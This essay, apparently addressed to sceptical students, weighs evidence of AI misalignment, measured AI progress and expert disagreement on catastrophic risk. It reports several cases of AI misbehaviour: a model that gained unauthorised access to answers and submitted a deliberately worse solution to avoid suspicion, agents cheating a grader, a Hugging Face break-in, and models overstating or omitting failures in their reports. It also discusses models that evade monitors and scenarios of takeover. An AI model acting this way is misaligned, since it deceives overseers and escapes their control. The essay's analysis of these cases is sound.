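Much of the evidence also comes from situations that researchers designed to produce a conflict. Højmark and colleagues used unfinished models, gave them false information and tested them mostly on programming. They checked their method on three models, each trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. But it did poorly with the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Experiments like these show that a behaviour is possible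 and what makes it more likely, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

Some of the evidence is less artificial because it comes from tests designed to measure ability, not to trap the model. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also report that METR, which tests models before release, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

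Other failures are ordinary defects. If Claude Code misreads a folder's name and deletes a user's files, it has made a mistake, and the students were right to call this a faulty product. One way to tell a mistake from misalignment is to ask whether better information would have prevented the harm. Claude Code would not have deleted the files if it had known the right folder. At Hugging Face, the agents might have stopped earlier if they had known how the grader worked, but most of them would already have cheated.

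The model's failure to mention the missing file is harder to classify. It may have lost track of the obstacle during a long job, which would be a mistake. Or it may have learned that reporting success tends to score better than reporting trouble, which would be misalignment. The extra instructions in Codex worked, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reminder would help a forgetful model, and a model that had learned to report whatever scores well would also comply with an explicit demand.

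How much rare failures matter depends on how widely people use a model and what they let it control. If an agent oversteps once in 10,000 tasks and people give it ten million tasks a day, almost every user will find it obedient, but it will still overstep a thousand times a day. Most of those cases may be trivial, but a student who finds a chatbot reliable and a developer who worries about the same model can both be right.

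### Why students may not notice progress

The students' second claim, that AI is not improving quickly, reflects what they used it for. The models of 2023 could already write a passable short essay or answer a typical homework question. Once a model does a job well enough, further improvement is hard to notice on that job. The students never gave the 2023 models university-level research or large software projects, so they didn't see those models fail.

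Their demands also grew. The instructor suggested that a student asks harder questions at 19 than at 16 without noticing the change, so a chatbot that improves at the same pace will not seem to improve. Similarly, many people would say that their phone has hardly changed in ten years, but they would notice the difference if they had to use the old one for a day.

How the students used AI probably also hid some of the improvement from them. Many never gave the chatbot their course readings or slides, got poor answers and blamed the model. Their professors also kept telling them that AI was unreliable. People in computing can miss the improvement too. One reader of the instructor's account described a brother who had just graduated in software engineering, used only the free version of ChatGPT and had never heard of Claude Code.

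Agents benefit far more than chatbots from small gains in reliability. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent. The table compares a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time with one that does so 99.5 per cent of the time.

| Steps in the task | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
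| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 200 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

Someone who asks single questions would barely notice the difference between these models, but on 200-step jobs they would find the first useless and the second right more than a third of the time. The figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, but they show how an improvement that is hard to notice in a chat can make a large difference in a long project.

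Giving a 2023 model and a current one the same long task, preferably one the students have tried themselves, might be more convincing than the instructor's session with GPT-2.

### Measured progress

The Remote Labor Index measures performance on long tasks of this kind. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026.

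Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 per cent in the same results, so a client who used either of them would have seen only about half the improvement. But both still scored roughly eight times as high as the best agent of the year before.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct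 the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This also answers the students' point about chess computers. A chess program can only play chess, while the Claude models that people use for homework and software belong to the same family as the system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This gives students a better reason than an instructor's word to accept the difference between narrow and general intelligence.

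Progress has been uneven, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared training methods invented by AI models with a recent one invented by humans. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Neither had seen the human method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about it and still did not fully solve the task.

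One possible reason for the contrast with mathematics is the speed of feedback. Lean can check at once whether a step in a proof is valid, so a model can try many steps and keep the ones that work. Testing an idea for training AI requires slow and expensive experiments, and the results may be ambiguous. The models' written reports in Epoch AI's test also overstated what they had achieved.

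## Where well-informed people still disagree

A person can know a great deal about what AI systems have done and still think a disaster very unlikely. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tested whether such doubts would fade after weeks of argument with people who know the case for concern well. Both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started, which suggests that the doubts don't come mainly from misunderstanding.

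### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers gave them incentives to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words but their views barely converged, and they disagreed about AI more than about any other danger.

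The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12 per cent among experts and 2.13 per cent among superforecasters.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions can now be checked, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an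 average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

The experts' forecasting record doesn't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk. Experts on climate technology were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50.

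### Eight weeks of argument

The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many people in the tournament had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussing them alongside dozens of other questions was too little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up designed partly to check this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

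Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. The organisers found them partly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

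The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most questioned specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. Over April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

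| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outdoes human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
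| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence in the first two rows had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

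Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap between these 22 people. They were unusual, though, because the organisers had picked them for their strong disagreement. Someone with a settled view and a forecasting record to protect may be harder to persuade than a student who has never thought about the subject.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affected the result, because it covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a reasonable number of people alive would not count, although the misalignment argument is about exactly that kind of outcome. One reader of the results, whose odds were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

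The sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

### What kept them apart

Almost everyone expected very capable AI this century, so the groups' disagreement had to come from what they expected to happen afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics also expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do.

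Moderate disagreements on four such questions can produce a very large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires the worrying answer to all four. Someone who gives each worrying answer a 70 per cent chance, given the worrying answers to the earlier questions, arrives at 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Someone who gives each a 20 per cent chance arrives at 0.16 per cent. The participants did not calculate their forecasts this way, but the two results are close to the actual medians. If the second person adopted the first person's estimate on one question, their total would rise only to 0.56 per cent.

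That helps to explain why the search for cruxes was disappointing. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar testing group, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

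Theoretical arguments mostly did not persuade the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The concerned group would be reassured by several years of progress without such demonstrations. The Hugging Face break-in is only a partial demonstration, because OpenAI did not report any agent trying to avoid shutdown.

Otherwise the two groups wanted to know different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about progress in alignment research, and those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability take up much of the public debate, but they would have changed neither group's views much. Both groups would have learned a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds. The organisers think this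 is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of view suggests new evidence, though conformity could have the same effect.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Slow change is a sensible default, and individual forecasters in the tournament did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change. But that rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. AI had also already moved faster than the forecasters expected.

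### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In the April and May survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, experts expected it around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

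The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The question included misuse and accidents, so neither figure estimates the risk from misalignment alone.

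Superforecasters no longer seem less worried than experts about every AI risk. They gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. Such an event would be far less severe than extinction, which superforecasters may well still consider less likely than experts do.

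These forecasts are already becoming outdated. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the spring survey had closed. Both surveys also predate the autumn's mathematical results.

### "AI as normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for staying calm about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. A new method may appear suddenly, but businesses then have to redesign products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects on society to take decades.

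Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control during that time, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, incoherent. On misalignment, they argue that nobody would give an important job, such as running a factory, to a system that had not proved itself in less important ones. A machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip maximiser would, they say, fail at those earlier jobs.

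The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* bases its prediction about jobs on slow adoption, and its view of misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A reader can therefore accept that offices will change slowly and still worry about AI-designed viruses or misalignment.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that adoption will be slow, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. Individuals have adopted chatbots quickly. Slow adoption also offers the least protection inside AI companies, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

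The promotion argument has a weakness too, because it assumes that good behaviour in small jobs reliably predicts good behaviour in big ones. A model that recognises when people are testing it could earn a promotion it doesn't deserve. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restricted access and outside monitoring work whether or not a model is honest. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides, since monitoring would probably have caught it sooner, but OpenAI had not switched the monitoring on.

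*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but a comforting view can still be correct. In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves found it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because a single product is weak evidence of how a technology will develop. The same caution applies to anyone who adopts the opposite view after one spectacular proof.

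### Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has spent years surveying researchers about AI risk and takes it seriously. But in 2022 she published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which looks for gaps in the claims that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for us, and that such systems could overpower humanity.

She doubts the first claim because "goal-directed" covers very different things. A person who wants to get fit has a goal, but also skips the gym, changes plans and cares about many other things. Customers will pay for software that gets things done, which is a reason to expect AI with goals in this loose sense, but a much weaker reason to expect a system that subordinates everything to a single end. A believer can answer that developers reward agents for finishing long and difficult tasks, which favours persistence,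 though persistence at a task still falls short of a lasting ambition.

On the second claim, Grace points to computer-generated faces. Systems trained on photographs produce convincing faces, without missing anything vital such as noses, even though nobody has written down exactly what makes a face look human. Grace suggests that AI systems might learn human values equally well, with errors too small to matter. How far the analogy holds depends on how well people can check the work, because a grader can overlook a false report more easily than a missing nose.

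Grace objects that the argument as a whole seems to prove too much about corporations. A large company can do things no individual can, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare. By similar reasoning, companies should have ruined us already. They do a good deal of harm, but people also regulate them, compete with them and live fairly well alongside them. Believers usually answer that a company can't copy its best employee a million times, and that it is made of people, who need food and air, sometimes refuse orders and talk to journalists. These differences are real, but they mostly concern how powerful AI becomes. The comparison still works against someone who reasons directly from "capable and slightly misaligned" to "catastrophe".

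### Leaving it to ordinary development

Many of the researchers Gates interviewed expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work. Developers have a commercial reason to do so, because customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores them and will quickly complain if an agent wrecks their database. Companies also have far more money to spend on the problem than any charity.

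Commercial pressure works best on the failures customers notice. If a model leaves an awkward fact out of a report and the client is pleased, the market has rewarded the omission. Someone who trusts commercial pressure to correct faults could point out that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could complain, which suggests that companies also look for faults unprompted. People who find misalignment arguments convincing would say that the next model may arrive before anyone understands what went wrong with the last. Engineers in other fields have usually had years between one generation of a machine and the next, and people disagree about whether AI developers will have that long.

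### Three positions from November 2026

In a podcast discussion, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agreed on more than the host expected. Their main disagreement is over what happens when AI does AI research (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate this research in 2027. Better AI would then use the same computers more efficiently to build still better AI, and progress would probably accelerate a lot.

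Erdil doubts that the feedback would last long without more computing power and data. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion of this kind will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, though he rejected the host's suggestion that he thought everyone would probably be dead by then.

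Well-informed people also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's models are mostly pleasant to deal with. This may reflect what the models are actually like, which would be good news about their successors, or it may reflect what pleases graders, in which case it may not last once the models are more powerful than the people grading them.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, is more alarmed. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him warning an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if developers move as fast as they can. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within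 a year. He wants to pause improvements to the most advanced AI until security and alignment catch up.

Erdil is the sceptic of the three, but he still gives a one in five chance to something that would transform the world within about two years. He and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan in either case. None of the three would agree with a newcomer who thinks the whole subject is science fiction.

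### Four cruxes

The philosopher Dan Williams observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that forecasts of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. People can agree on the direction but disagree about the speed and extent. Separating the two claims makes it easier to say what evidence would count for or against each.

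| Crux | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI improve once it does most AI research? | Progress speeds up sharply while computing power grows no faster than before | Companies hand most of their research to AI and progress keeps its old pace |
| Does training produce stable goals that nobody intended? | A finished model pursues the same unintended aim across unrelated tasks, even after more safety training | Several generations of more capable models show less reward-seeking, in tests they can't recognise |
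| Will failures give warning? | Investigators find that a widely used model had evaded its monitors for months | Tests reveal each new kind of failure before it does serious harm outside |
| Will institutions respond in time? | A serious incident changes no rule or practice within a year | Governments or companies hold back profitable models until they pass independent tests |

The evidence on how fast AI will advance is still mixed. AI has made great progress in mathematics but did poorly when Epoch AI asked it to invent a new training method. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work all day and sees no sign of an intelligence explosion. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that models have been less useful because they are weak at learning. If models start to learn a job over several months, as a new employee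 does, one of the better reasons to expect slow change will disappear.

The most direct evidence about goals is that reward-seeking grew in unfinished versions of o3. Repeating those experiments on finished models from successive generations would come close to the test in the table.

OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in didn't reach the people who needed them, so the incident is evidence about institutions as much as about failures. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

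The pace of progress affects all the other answers. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what happens next. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.
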